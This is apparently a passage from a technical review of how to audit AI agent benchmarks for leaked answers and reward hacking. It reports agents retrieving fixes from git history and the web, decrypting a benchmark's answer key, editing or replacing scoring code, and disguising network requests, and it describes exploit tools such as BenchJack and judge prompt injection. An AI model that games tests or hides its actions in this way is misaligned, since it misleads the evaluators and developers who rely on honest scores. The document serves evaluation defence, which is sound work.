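Static checks work well for this route, because everything the agent could find is already in the image. It is safer to list every commit that is not an ancestor of the task's starting commit than to list commits dated after the bug report, since a developer may write a fix on a separate branch weeks before merging it. The auditor should also list stored commits that no branch, tag or other reference points to, because deleting a tag leaves its commits in git's storage until git clears out unused data.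 Gui saw models search that storage for deleted commits.

Evaluators also have to decide how much commit history to delete. If they remove only the commits made after the bug report, the agent can still see when and why earlier developers changed a function. Jain's stricter harness removes the whole history and starts a new one with a single commit. This is simpler and harder to get wrong, but it removes information that a working engineer would have.

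### Answers on the web

Web access is much harder to audit because nobody can list everything an agent might find. In Jain's study of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web in 57% of runs, and searched the git history for the fix in 9%. An agent working on a problem in the Apache Druid database queried GitHub's API for the files that the original fix had modified, and the response also included the changes to each file.

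Agents may turn to the web when the local history isn't enough. In *preventing agent cheating*, the company Superconductor reports 49 contaminated solutions on its own benchmark. In 12 of them, the agent used GitHub's search or command-line tool. One Grok 4.5 agent searched GitHub, tried several names in the local repository, and fetched the branch that contained the solution.

Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common with newer, more sophisticated models, but Dan and colleagues' results complicate this. With the network open, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark and may have used different prompts, which could explain much of the difference. Jain notes that agents made more attempts to find the answer when prompted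 to keep working without stopping.

An auditor can learn a lot from the network rules. A *block-list* forbids only named sites, so it fails whenever a solution appears on an unlisted one. An *allow-list* permits only named sites. Dan and colleagues allow connections only to the server that runs the model. Jain's harness also allows package registries, so that agents can install software. But registries often carry later releases of the library that the agent is supposed to fix, and those releases contain the solution. CAISI found that o3 used access meant for installing packages to read newer code.

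The container's network rules may also not cover some of the agent's tools. A model's developer may run web searches on its own servers and send back the results without the container contacting the site. Dan and colleagues therefore disabled those tools separately.

### BrowseComp and its encrypted answers

BrowseComp tests web search, so evaluators can't cut off web access and can only try to keep the agent away from pages that give the answers. Some of the benchmark's 1,266 questions have leaked in the usual way, through pages that discuss the benchmark and print its answers. An agent can open such a page by accident while searching for facts in the question. It may also find traces that other agents' searches unintentionally left on websites during earlier runs.

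Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally gave two BrowseComp scores that later turned out to include unintended solutions. Anthropic found them with an improved detection method and corrected the scores in two different ways:

| Setup | Unintended solutions found | Correction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
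| Several agents working together | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the problems again; 8 were still right | 86.81% | 86.57% |

If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong in the second setup, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. The choice of method therefore changed the score by about 0.6 points.

Opus 4.6 was able to decrypt the answer key, as described earlier, because the benchmark's makers had published the encrypted questions and answers along with the means to decrypt them. Encryption keeps the text out of search results and makes it less likely to end up in training data, but it doesn't stop an agent that can find the file and run code. A web search for the plain-text answers would not have revealed this leak.

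Anthropic's corrections suggest that all these routes together had little effect on the score. Even the 11 solutions in the second setup were less than 1% of the questions. The decryption matters more as evidence of what an agent can do when it suspects it is being tested. However, the counts include only the cases that Anthropic detected, and its original method had missed all 14. Anthropic also missed cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It used a block-list and had another model review every transcript for signs that Claude had found leaked answers, but a better method found three more cases after publication.

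For search benchmarks, static checks can therefore do little more than find known answer pages to block. An auditor has to look at what the agent opened and, ideally, block those pages and repeat the questions. Stopping the agent from running code would have prevented the decryption but might make the agent worse at legitimate research.

### Cursor's sealed re-run

Jain's study for Cursor combined a transcript audit with a *sealed re-run*, which repeats the same tasks with one or more channels closed. The AI auditor that attributed 63% of Opus 4.8's successes to retrieval read 731 transcripts without knowing which runs had passed. Cursor then re-ran the tasks without the git history, which the harness restored for scoring, and with network access limited to package registries. This lowered Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro by 14 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 21.

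Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains similar tasks in several programming languages. These are some of the results, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets:

| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
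| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

With the seal in place, Opus 4.6 rose from last of these six models to third, and Composer 2.5 fell from third to last. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from about 15 points to 6, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two came from access that the seal removed.

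Coding ability doesn't seem to explain which models benefit from a leak. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 scored within 5 points of one another in the sealed harness, but sealing had lowered their scores by 0.3, 3.4 and 7.5 points respectively. This fits the idea that models learn to use leaked answers during training, although they may also differ in how much they rely on the web for legitimate help.

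Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which it builds from private code. Evidence that public benchmarks leak makes CursorBench look more valuable. But the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro was for Cursor's own model, and Cursor would have little reason to exaggerate that. Dan and colleagues found an effect of similar size. The 114 tasks that their model no longer solved with GitHub blocked amount to about 16 points on the 731-task benchmark.

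The part of the drop that came from git history may be out of date, because Cursor used images that predated SWE-bench's correction. The rest, which came from the web, still applies because the fixes are still online.

### What a sealed re-run can measure

A sealed re-run is the most direct way to measure inflation, but only if nothing else changes. The agent's version, prompt, time limit and reasoning setting all have to stay the same. Suppose an evaluator runs *n* tasks once with the channels open and once with them closed. Let *b* be the number of tasks that the agent passes only with the channels open, and *c* the number that it passes only with them closed. Then, approximately:

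inflation = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Dan and colleagues cite an example from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro. After the leaks were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the leaks had inflated the model's score by 23.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. Closing a leak shouldn't help an agent, so the 15 new passes are probably due to chance. A similar number of the 186 new failures may be too, which is why the formula subtracts *c*.

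The evaluator should rerun every task, not just the suspicious passes. Some suspicious passes will fail the second time by chance, so rerunning only those makes the leak look larger than it is. Anthropic's correction for its group of agents has this bias, though it can't have mattered much with only 11 problems.

A seal can also make tasks impossible by blocking something they legitimately need. Some projects, for example, download files when they run their tests. Dan and colleagues close the network while the agent works and reopen it for scoring, because 32 tasks download material at that stage. An evaluator can detect many such faults by checking whether the reference solution still passes in the sealed harness.

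Cursor's seal also blocked legitimate documentation, which is harder to allow for. Opus 4.6 is a partial control. It lost less than 1 point on each benchmark, so the tasks evidently don't require online documentation. But Opus 4.8 may consult documentation more often, and so may have lost some legitimate help. An evaluator could test this by adding a copy of the documentation from before the fix to the sealed container. Any points the model regained would be the part of the drop caused by missing documentation.

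Even a perfect seal blocks only the answers an agent could reach during a run. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent a model from reproducing fixes from its training data. A score from a sealed run can therefore still be higher than the model would get on new bugs.

### Traffic logs

A traffic log records the connections an agent makes during a run. It is most useful for leaks on the web, where the configuration shows only what the agent could reach. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists signs of retrieval, including downloads of patch files, requests for the list of files in a merged change, and searches that repeat the exact wording of a benchmark issue. For local history, the signs are commands such as `git log -S`, which searches past changes for a piece of text, and lookups of tags or the reflog. These commands create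 no network traffic, so the auditor has to find them in the transcript, by hand or with a scanner.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple log shows which site the agent visited but not which page. A connection to GitHub could mean that the agent read the fix or a manual. The harness can record full addresses if all traffic goes through a proxy, a server that decrypts and forwards each request. Even then, the log will not include searches that the model's developer runs on its own servers. Labels on the traffic can also be false. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the server that ran the model. The network lock blocked the request, but a log based on the label would have shown nothing unusual.

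A log showing that an agent downloaded the fix doesn't prove that the agent needed it to succeed. The agent may have solved the problem first and looked up the answer to check its work.

### Planted markers

An auditor can test whether a solution came from a particular place by planting a marker there. Prasad and colleagues did something related when they planted shortcuts in prediction problems to see which agents would take them. In a coding benchmark, the auditor could put an altered version of the fix in the git history, with an unusually worded error message. If the agent's solution contains the same wording, the agent almost certainly copied the altered fix. This adaptation is a proposal, not an established practice.

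When the same fix is available in several places, markers have an advantage over a sealed re-run. Closing one channel may leave the score unchanged because the agent switches to another. If the auditor puts a different marker in each of the build folder, the git history and a proxy's copy of the GitHub page, the auditor can see which source the agent used without closing any of them.

A missing marker is weak evidence that an agent did not use a leaked fix, because the agent can rewrite the fix in its own way. Markers therefore work better for questions with short answers. If the auditor uses the proxy to replace the answer on a leaked BrowseComp page with a false one, an agent that relies on the page will submit the false answer. A careful agent might check the answer against other sources and reject it, so markers give a lower bound on how often agents use a channel. Marked runs should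 not count towards the score, since the auditor has changed what the agent could find.

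## Reward channels

An agent that can't find the answer may still exploit how the harness scores it. The *reward channel* is the path from an agent's behaviour to its score. It includes the tests or reward function, their inputs, and any results the agent receives while working. An agent *reads* the channel if it learns something about the task from the scoring that it wouldn't learn under the claim conditions. It *influences* the channel if it raises its score without doing the task any better. An evaluator has to withhold information to prevent reading, and put the scorer and its inputs out of the agent's reach to prevent influence.

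### Reading the reward

Visible tests are a leak when they also decide the score, because the agent can then write code that does nothing but return the right value for each tested input. Other visible tests aren't necessarily a leak, since engineers usually have some tests for the code they are changing.

Feedback from hidden tests reveals less, but it can still determine whether an agent passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description. An agent with only the description would have to guess the name, but the error message from a single failed submission would reveal it. If the evaluator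 hides the message without fixing the test, correct solutions will still fail.

In reinforcement learning, designers often add *shaped rewards*, small rewards for progress that make training easier. For example, a robot looking for a key might get a reward for each step that takes it closer. If it also receives these rewards as an input during the test, it can find the key by checking which steps earn a reward. A robot in a real house would get no such hints, so the evaluator should withhold the rewards during the test.

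The rule for ending an episode can also give the goal away. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied methods that learn from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward that someone has written. One such method, GAIL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The classifier's output *D* is between 0 and 1, and a common version of the method rewards the agent for each step by

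*r* = −log(1 − *D*)

This reward is never negative and stops when the episode ends, so the agent benefits from keeping the episode going whatever the expert did. In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, the episode ends if the robot falls. The robot therefore learns from this reward to stay upright even if the classifier has learned nothing.

To measure this effect, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier that always output 0.5, which gave the agent a constant reward of about 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. If people take a Hopper score as evidence that a method learns from demonstrations, the termination rule is a leak. The experiment doesn't show how much the rule inflates the score of a fully trained agent, which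 might have learned to stay upright from the demonstrations anyway.

The same reward makes agents worse at tasks that they should finish quickly. In one of the paper's examples, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, but an agent could go back to state 1 once before finishing. The reward is 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and 0 for going back. With a discount of 1% per step, the expert's route earns about 1.8 in total and the detour about 2.4. An auditor who tested this method only on Hopper would see that it helps there but would not find this problem.

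### Repeated submission

Even a bare "pass" or "fail" leaks information if the agent can keep submitting until it passes. If each submission has a probability *p* of passing by luck, the probability that at least one of *k* independent submissions passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an agent has a 10% chance of passing a task by luck, its chance of passing at least once in ten scored tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An agent with no ability to do the tasks would then appear to solve most of them.

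The true figure may be lower if the chance of a lucky pass varies between tasks, or higher if the agent learns from its failures. Suppose half the tasks have a 20% chance of a lucky pass and the other half have none. The average for one try is still 10%, but ten tries give only about 45%, because guessing never works on the second half. If instead the answer is one of ten options and the agent never repeats a guess, it is certain to succeed within ten tries.

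Luck matters much less when answers are hard to guess. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the agent has to submit a secret string. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined tried to guess the string on at least one of 40 tasks, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses was right.

Allowing several submissions is legitimate if the claim is about work where the agent would get the same feedback, such as a programming contest that reports a verdict after each entry. Otherwise, it is better to repeat the runs with a single submission and tell the agent about the limit. Rescoring the existing runs using only the first submission can underestimate the agent, because an agent that has been told it has ten tries may use the first as a rough draft.

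### Influencing the score

A reinforcement-learning agent can influence its score by choosing when an episode ends. Suppose a robot arm loses one point per step until it touches a block, and the episode also ends if the arm hits the edge of the table. Touching the block takes 20 steps, for a return of −20. Hitting the edge takes 5 steps, for a return of −5, so the arm gets a better score by failing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency *termination bias*.

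For methods that learn from demonstrations, Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of implicitly setting that reward to zero. The classifier can then judge whether the expert would have ended the episode there. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this can hinder learning when only some of the ways an episode can end count as success. An evaluator can more simply report the share of episodes in which the arm touches the block and ignore the return.

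Language-model agents can often edit the program that scores them. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three machine-learning tasks in which the training code, the evaluation code and the test data were all in the agent's workspace. A separate copy of the evaluation code, out of the agent's reach, could calculate the true score. They compared four levels of protection, first with scripted attacks:

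| Protection | Altering the evaluation code | Reading test data during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Score calculated with the separate copy | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Test data locked during training | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Each result held in all 120 runs for each of the two models. Closing one channel did nothing to close the other.

Atinafu and Cohen then asked agents to improve the score, without suggesting that they tamper with anything. The agents altered the evaluation code in half of the runs and never read the test data during training. None of the edits had any effect when the separate copy calculated the score. This protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

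The figure of one half pools equal numbers of runs from two agent designs and was the same for both language models, so one design may have edited the evaluation code every time and the other never. The models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were also much weaker than current ones. The experiment shows convincingly that the protection works against these edits, but it provides little evidence of how often a modern agent would attempt them.

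A password or a model judge doesn't necessarily protect the scorer. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the password stopped an agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could score 100% without doing the jobs. When a model judges an agent's text, the agent can include instructions to the judge in it. Judges can also be wrong without any interference. In WebArena, one accepted a travel time of 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63.

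### BenchJack

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find such flaws before anyone runs an agent. It is a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) that examines a benchmark and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. They derived eight classes of flaw from past cases of reward hacking and turned them into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. The table summarises the classes and the main repairs.

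| Class | How to recognise it | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share a container or a process | Run the scorer in a separate environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can open the reference answers | Keep them out of the agent's environment |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | The scorer runs the agent's text as part of its own program | Treat submissions as data and check their format |
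| LLM-judge prompt injection | Nothing in the judge's prompt separates the agent's text from the instructions | Mark off the agent's text, and check the verdict with fixed rules where possible |
| Weak string matching | A reply that lists many possible answers passes | Require an exact or nearly exact match for short answers |
| Evaluation logic gaps | A task can pass without a real check of the work, for example when the scorer crashes | Count errors as failures and test the scorer with empty replies |
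| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts a log or result file that the agent could have written | Recalculate the result out of the agent's reach |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or network access that the task doesn't need | Grant only what the task needs |

An audit has three stages:

1. *Reconnaissance.* BenchJack finds the code that runs and scores the tasks, lists every task, and maps the points where the scorer handles something the agent controls.
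2. *Flaw scan.* It looks for each of the eight classes and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
3. *Exploit construction.* It writes a working exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. It can't, for example, alter the benchmark before the run starts.

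The third stage matters because a language model can easily report a flaw that isn't real, while a score from the official harness is much harder to dispute.

In the first two stages, BenchJack can also use static tools, including scanners for risky Python code and container settings, and a program that maps trust boundaries from the structure of the code. These tools work well when a flaw has a recognisable form. For example, a simple search will find every use of Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. Wang and colleagues found fixed rules least effective for flaws of logic, such as a judge that the agent's text can sway or a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. The auditor has to understand what the task is supposed to test in order to find such flaws.

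A small gap in SWE-bench's harness lets an agent change its own score. The harness restores the official test files before scoring but leaves in place other files that the agent has added. The testing program automatically loads certain configuration files, so code that the agent puts in one can change the result reported for every test. Wang and colleagues used this gap to pass almost all of the tasks.

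An audit using BenchJack covered ten benchmarks in software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, the exploit passed every task in the database section but less than 90% overall.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, but this total is a poor guide to how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so a benchmark with thirty faulty tasks may be less vulnerable than one with a single flaw in its harness. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they and misplaced trust in the agent's output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores.

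The exploit rates are also lower limits, because a different exploit can work on more tasks in the same benchmark. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports an earlier result of 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing, and BenchJack later exceeded 90%.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and its list of flaws. The repairs blocked almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack audited the repaired benchmarks for new exploits, the exploit rate had fallen by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, were among those still easy to exploit.

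The four started with better designs, such as stronger isolation and scorers that read results in a fixed format. When the agent and the scorer share a process, a repair can block one method of interference but leaves many others. The evaluator has to move the scorer out of that process, which is close to a redesign.

Within three rounds of attack and repair, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on all four benchmarks, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. A stronger auditor might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. Repairs can also make a scorer reject good work, so after each round an evaluator should check that the reference solutions still pass.

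### What could be exploited and what was

BenchJack's figures measure what an agent could exploit, not how much of any published score came from exploits. For example, an agent could pass almost every task in SWE-bench Verified by interfering with the tests, but the agents on its leaderboard may not have done so.

CAISI searched its past runs for successful cheating, and Hamin and Edelman report the results as lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by gaming the tests in 0.2% of runs, for example by disabling a failing check in the code. Several models also edited the test files, but this never worked because the harness restores those files before scoring. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known software vulnerability, they cheated successfully in 4.8% of runs. Some agents crashed the target server by flooding it with data, and the scorer counted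 the crash as a successful exploit of the vulnerability.

Those runs date from 2025 or earlier, and the search may have missed some cases. Newer models may find more of the gaps. Atinafu and Cohen's agents edited the scoring code far more often, even though they ran on weaker models, so a model's ability does not reliably predict how often it will interfere. An auditor has to examine the runs behind a particular score to find out whether it is inflated.

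The kind of flaw in a test also matters, because passing incorrect solutions raises scores while rejecting correct ones lowers them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks in its sample, and most of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Wang and colleagues instead cite the audit as showing that over half of the sample had tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

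### Null agents

The easiest dynamic check of a reward channel is to run a *null agent*, which does nothing, or nothing relevant to the task, and should score at the floor. The auditor runs it on every task and investigates each pass. The floor is not always zero. In CartPole, for example, even a policy that soon drops the pole earns some points. In such environments, the auditor can measure the floor with a policy that acts at random or always takes the same action.

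An agent that gave only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The benchmark's scorer compares the customer database at the end of the run with the database as it should be, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for certain text. If the right response is to refuse a refund, the database should not change, so an agent that never answers the customer leaves it in the correct state. A second trivial agent, which replied with the entire contents of the database, passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks because its reply contained the short text the scorer checked for.

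Several capable models have scored below the null agent, which does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks with their own general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 54%, while GPT-5 passed 30% and o3 passed 20%. If the null agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), then GPT-5, which passed 15, failed at least four tasks that the null agent passes, presumably because it changed bookings that it should have left alone.

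An evaluator can't correct these scores by subtracting 38 points, because an agent that refuses an improper request and explains why deserves to pass. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. If those include all 19 that the null agent passes, it solved only 8 of the other 31, or 26%. If they include none of the 19, it solved 27 of the 31, or 87%. Reporting results for the 19 tasks and the other 31 separately would remove this uncertainty. To repair the 19 tasks, the benchmark's makers could require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer about the refusal.

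Later versions of the benchmark need their own null-agent runs. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, so the 38% figure may not apply to that release.

Running a null agent, which takes no action, can rule out only the simplest flaws, because it can't reveal those that an agent must act to exploit. Every task in SWE-bench includes a test that fails before the repair, so an agent that changes nothing should score zero. BenchJack could still exploit almost all of the benchmark.

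*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding set of trial submissions to decide which official scorers to trust. For SWE-bench Verified, these are the reference solution, an empty patch, and the reference solution with one added line removed. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they include an empty run and a real run without its last change to the database. The scorer must accept the reference and give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. The researchers also delete individual checks from some scorers to see whether any trial submission exposes the loss. If none does, the submissions are too weak to show whether that check works. This method is good at finding tests that accept incomplete work, but it isn't designed to find ways of tampering with the scorer.

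### Tracing trust boundaries

A *trust boundary* separates what the agent controls from what the scorer relies on. To trace it, an auditor starts from the final score and works backwards through the code, listing everything that could change the result. For each item, the auditor asks whether the agent could have written or altered it. In a coding benchmark that runs its tests in the agent's own container, the beginning of the list might look like this:

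| What the score depends on | Can the agent change it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Official test files | No, if the harness restores them | None |
| Configuration files that the testing program loads | Yes | Apply only permitted changes to a clean copy of the code |
| The Python program that runs the tests | Yes, if the agent can replace installed software | Use a fresh container for scoring |
| The log of test results | Yes, if code from the agent runs alongside the tests | Record the results from outside that process |

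The third row covers the fake Python program that Dan and colleagues used to get a passing score on SWE-bench Pro.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) automates this tracing with a method similar to the one Yang and colleagues used to follow data through notebooks. *BenchShield* builds a graph of a task's files, programs and permissions, and marks what the agent controls, what should stay hidden from it, failures such as crashes, and material left over from earlier runs. It then follows these marks through each phase of the evaluation, from setup to the release of results. It warns if, for example, something the agent controls can reach the scorer without passing through the permitted submission. Language models help interpret facts that the code alone doesn't make clear, such as whether a setup file contains an answer.

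To test the method, Zheng and colleagues collected exploits from real runs on three benchmarks and had people identify each step. They then measured how many of the exploits BenchShield and BenchJack could reconstruct from the task files alone.

| Benchmark | BenchJack: all steps | BenchShield: all steps | BenchJack: exact channel | BenchShield: exact channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
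| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

The "all steps" columns give the share of exploits for which a tool found every type of weakness involved. The "exact channel" columns give the share of individual weaknesses for which the tool also named the specific path the agent took. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield did this for less than half of them.

The comparison favours BenchShield in one respect, because the researchers switched off BenchJack's exploit construction, the stage that distinguishes it from an ordinary scan. The figures also combine five attempts by each tool. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield found all the steps in 77% of cases across five audits, but a single audit found them in 66% on average. The figures measure only how many known exploits each tool found, not how many of its other warnings were false.

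Zheng and colleagues also calculated which exploits each kind of isolation would have prevented. Moving the scorer to a separate environment would have prevented the exploit in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for four types of weakness: exposed answers, control over the scorer's files, undeclared inputs and untrusted sources for the score. No form of isolation would have helped when the scorer treated a failure as a pass or when its standard for success was wrong.

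A submission can compromise a scorer even when the scorer is isolated. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agent's submission included a setting that turned off a crucial part of the checking. The scorer rebuilt the project in its own environment, but it applied this setting and gave full marks to an invalid proof. The evaluator needs to restrict what a submission may contain as well as where the scorer runs.

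Tracing alone doesn't show whether an agent used a path. In another task, which involved matching customer records, one agent worked out the matches from the data and another downloaded the hidden answers. Both got full marks. To separate such cases, BenchShield also records what happens during a run, including what the scorer receives and where the score comes from. In a test on 60 replayed exploits, it identified 50, left 8 undecided, and classed the other 2 as runs on a vulnerable task with no evidence of an exploit. It wrongly classed 3 of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks as exploits.

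### Comparing the three checks

Null agents, tracing and adversarial runs such as BenchJack's fail in different ways. A null agent costs almost nothing to run because it needs no language model, and any unexpected pass is firm evidence of a fault. Tracing covers paths that no agent has tried and shows where to put the boundary, but it can flag paths that don't work in practice, and it can't establish that a correctly protected test measures the right thing. A successful adversarial run proves that an exploit works and shows how many tasks it affects. If a run finds nothing, a stronger attacker might still find an exploit.

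For most benchmarks, it makes sense to run the null agent first and repair any task it passes. The auditor can then trace everything the scorer relies on and use adversarial runs to test whether a suspicious path can be exploited. If the agent and the scorer share an environment, the evaluator should separate them before starting adversarial runs, since the attacker will almost certainly succeed otherwise. Adversarial runs are most valuable after a repair, when the old exploit no longer works and the evaluator may wrongly assume that the channel is closed.

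## Side effects that carry information between runs

Even if no agent can tamper with the scorer, a run can score too high because of something that happened before it began. An earlier run may have left a finished solution on disk, or the harness may have left the right answer in memory.

A *side effect* here is a change that a run or the harness leaves behind and that reaches another run or the scorer. AI safety researchers usually use the term for unwanted changes that an agent makes to the world while pursuing its goal, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. In an evaluation audit, the vase matters only if it is still broken when the next run starts. A file in a download cache damages nothing, but it causes leakage if it gives a later run the answer.

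### What can persist after a run

In web tasks, the database usually carries information from one run to the next. Anthropic describes how WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, checks the site's own records to confirm that an agent placed an order. Suppose the task is to order a kettle. If an earlier run ordered one and the harness didn't restore the database, the next agent may pass without doing anything. The same fault can also lower the score if the first run bought the last kettle in stock, because the next agent then can't complete the task.

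A package cache keeps copies of downloaded software so that later installations are faster. If runs share a cache and one agent downloads a newer release of the library it is supposed to fix, the repaired code stays there for the next agent. This can also spoil a re-run without network access, because the cache still contains the fix. The agent finds it, its score hardly falls, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that network access made little difference.

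Some agents keep a memory from one task to the next on purpose. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Sakana AI that writes programs for graphics cards. It stores its successful programs in an archive and retrieves those from related tasks as examples for new ones. This is legitimate if the claim is about an agent with such an archive. It is a leak if people take the score to show how well the agent handles a task without earlier experience, or if the archive contains earlier attempts at the same task. Task order also matters, because the agent has more examples to draw on for the last task than for the first.

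### Leftover memory in KernelBench

The best-known leak through computer memory occurred when Sakana tested its agent on KernelBench. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics card (GPU). Each KernelBench task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the agent has to write a faster kernel that gives the same results. The *speedup* is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

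The harness ran the reference first, which allowed a kernel to pass without doing the work:

1. The reference computed the right result and left a copy in GPU memory. PyTorch marked that block of memory as free but did not erase it.
2. The agent's kernel asked for space for its own output, using a command such as `torch.empty`, which reserves memory without clearing it. PyTorch could hand it the same block.
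3. The kernel wrote nothing, or only part of the result.
4. The harness read the block, found the reference's result there, and marked the kernel as correct.

A kernel that does nothing also finishes almost at once, so it gets a huge speedup as well as a pass.

Sakana's paper, published on 20 February 2025, reported that the agent's kernels matched or beat the reference on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks and speedups of at least 50 on a few operations. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts then failed to verify the company's figures. Within four days, Sakana admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company already knew about this kind of fault before publishing, because it had discarded some early results in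 which the agent had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run.

METR, another evaluator, had noticed the problem a few days earlier. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (14 February 2025) describes removing one result from a modified version of KernelBench because the kernel was far too fast. METR believed that the kernel had been given the memory the reference implementation had used, which still held the answer.

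The effect of a few false results of this kind depends on how the evaluator averages them. Suppose 99 kernels have a true speedup of 1.5 and one that does nothing has an apparent speedup of 100. The ordinary average is about 2.5, the geometric mean is 1.56, and the median is 1.5. A handful of false results was therefore unlikely to change Sakana's median much, but could distort its list of the largest speedups.

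The leak's overall effect on Sakana's results is unknown. The company later built a stricter benchmark, and Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that the average speedup of a newer version of the agent on KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they left out compromised tasks. They excluded tasks for faults other than leftover memory, such as an inefficient reference or an output that hardly depends on the input, so the drop should not be attributed to leftover memory. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix, one of the operations with a speedup above 50 in the first paper, had an inefficient reference that even a legitimate kernel could easily beat.

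A kernel can also benefit from leftover memory by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a kernel that divided up its work incorrectly and read past the end of its data into uninitialised memory. KernelBench marked it as correct. The researchers sampled three kernels for each of the simplest tasks, had a language model write tests for possible flaws, and checked those tests by hand. They found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%, though that figure covers every kind of flaw the tests exposed, not just this one. Bugs in ordinary software can escape testing in the same way. *Racer* (2026), a study of 82 bugs in 23 GPU libraries, lists dependence on the state of memory as one reason bugs survive testing, since tests vary the inputs but not the state of memory.

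### Later repairs

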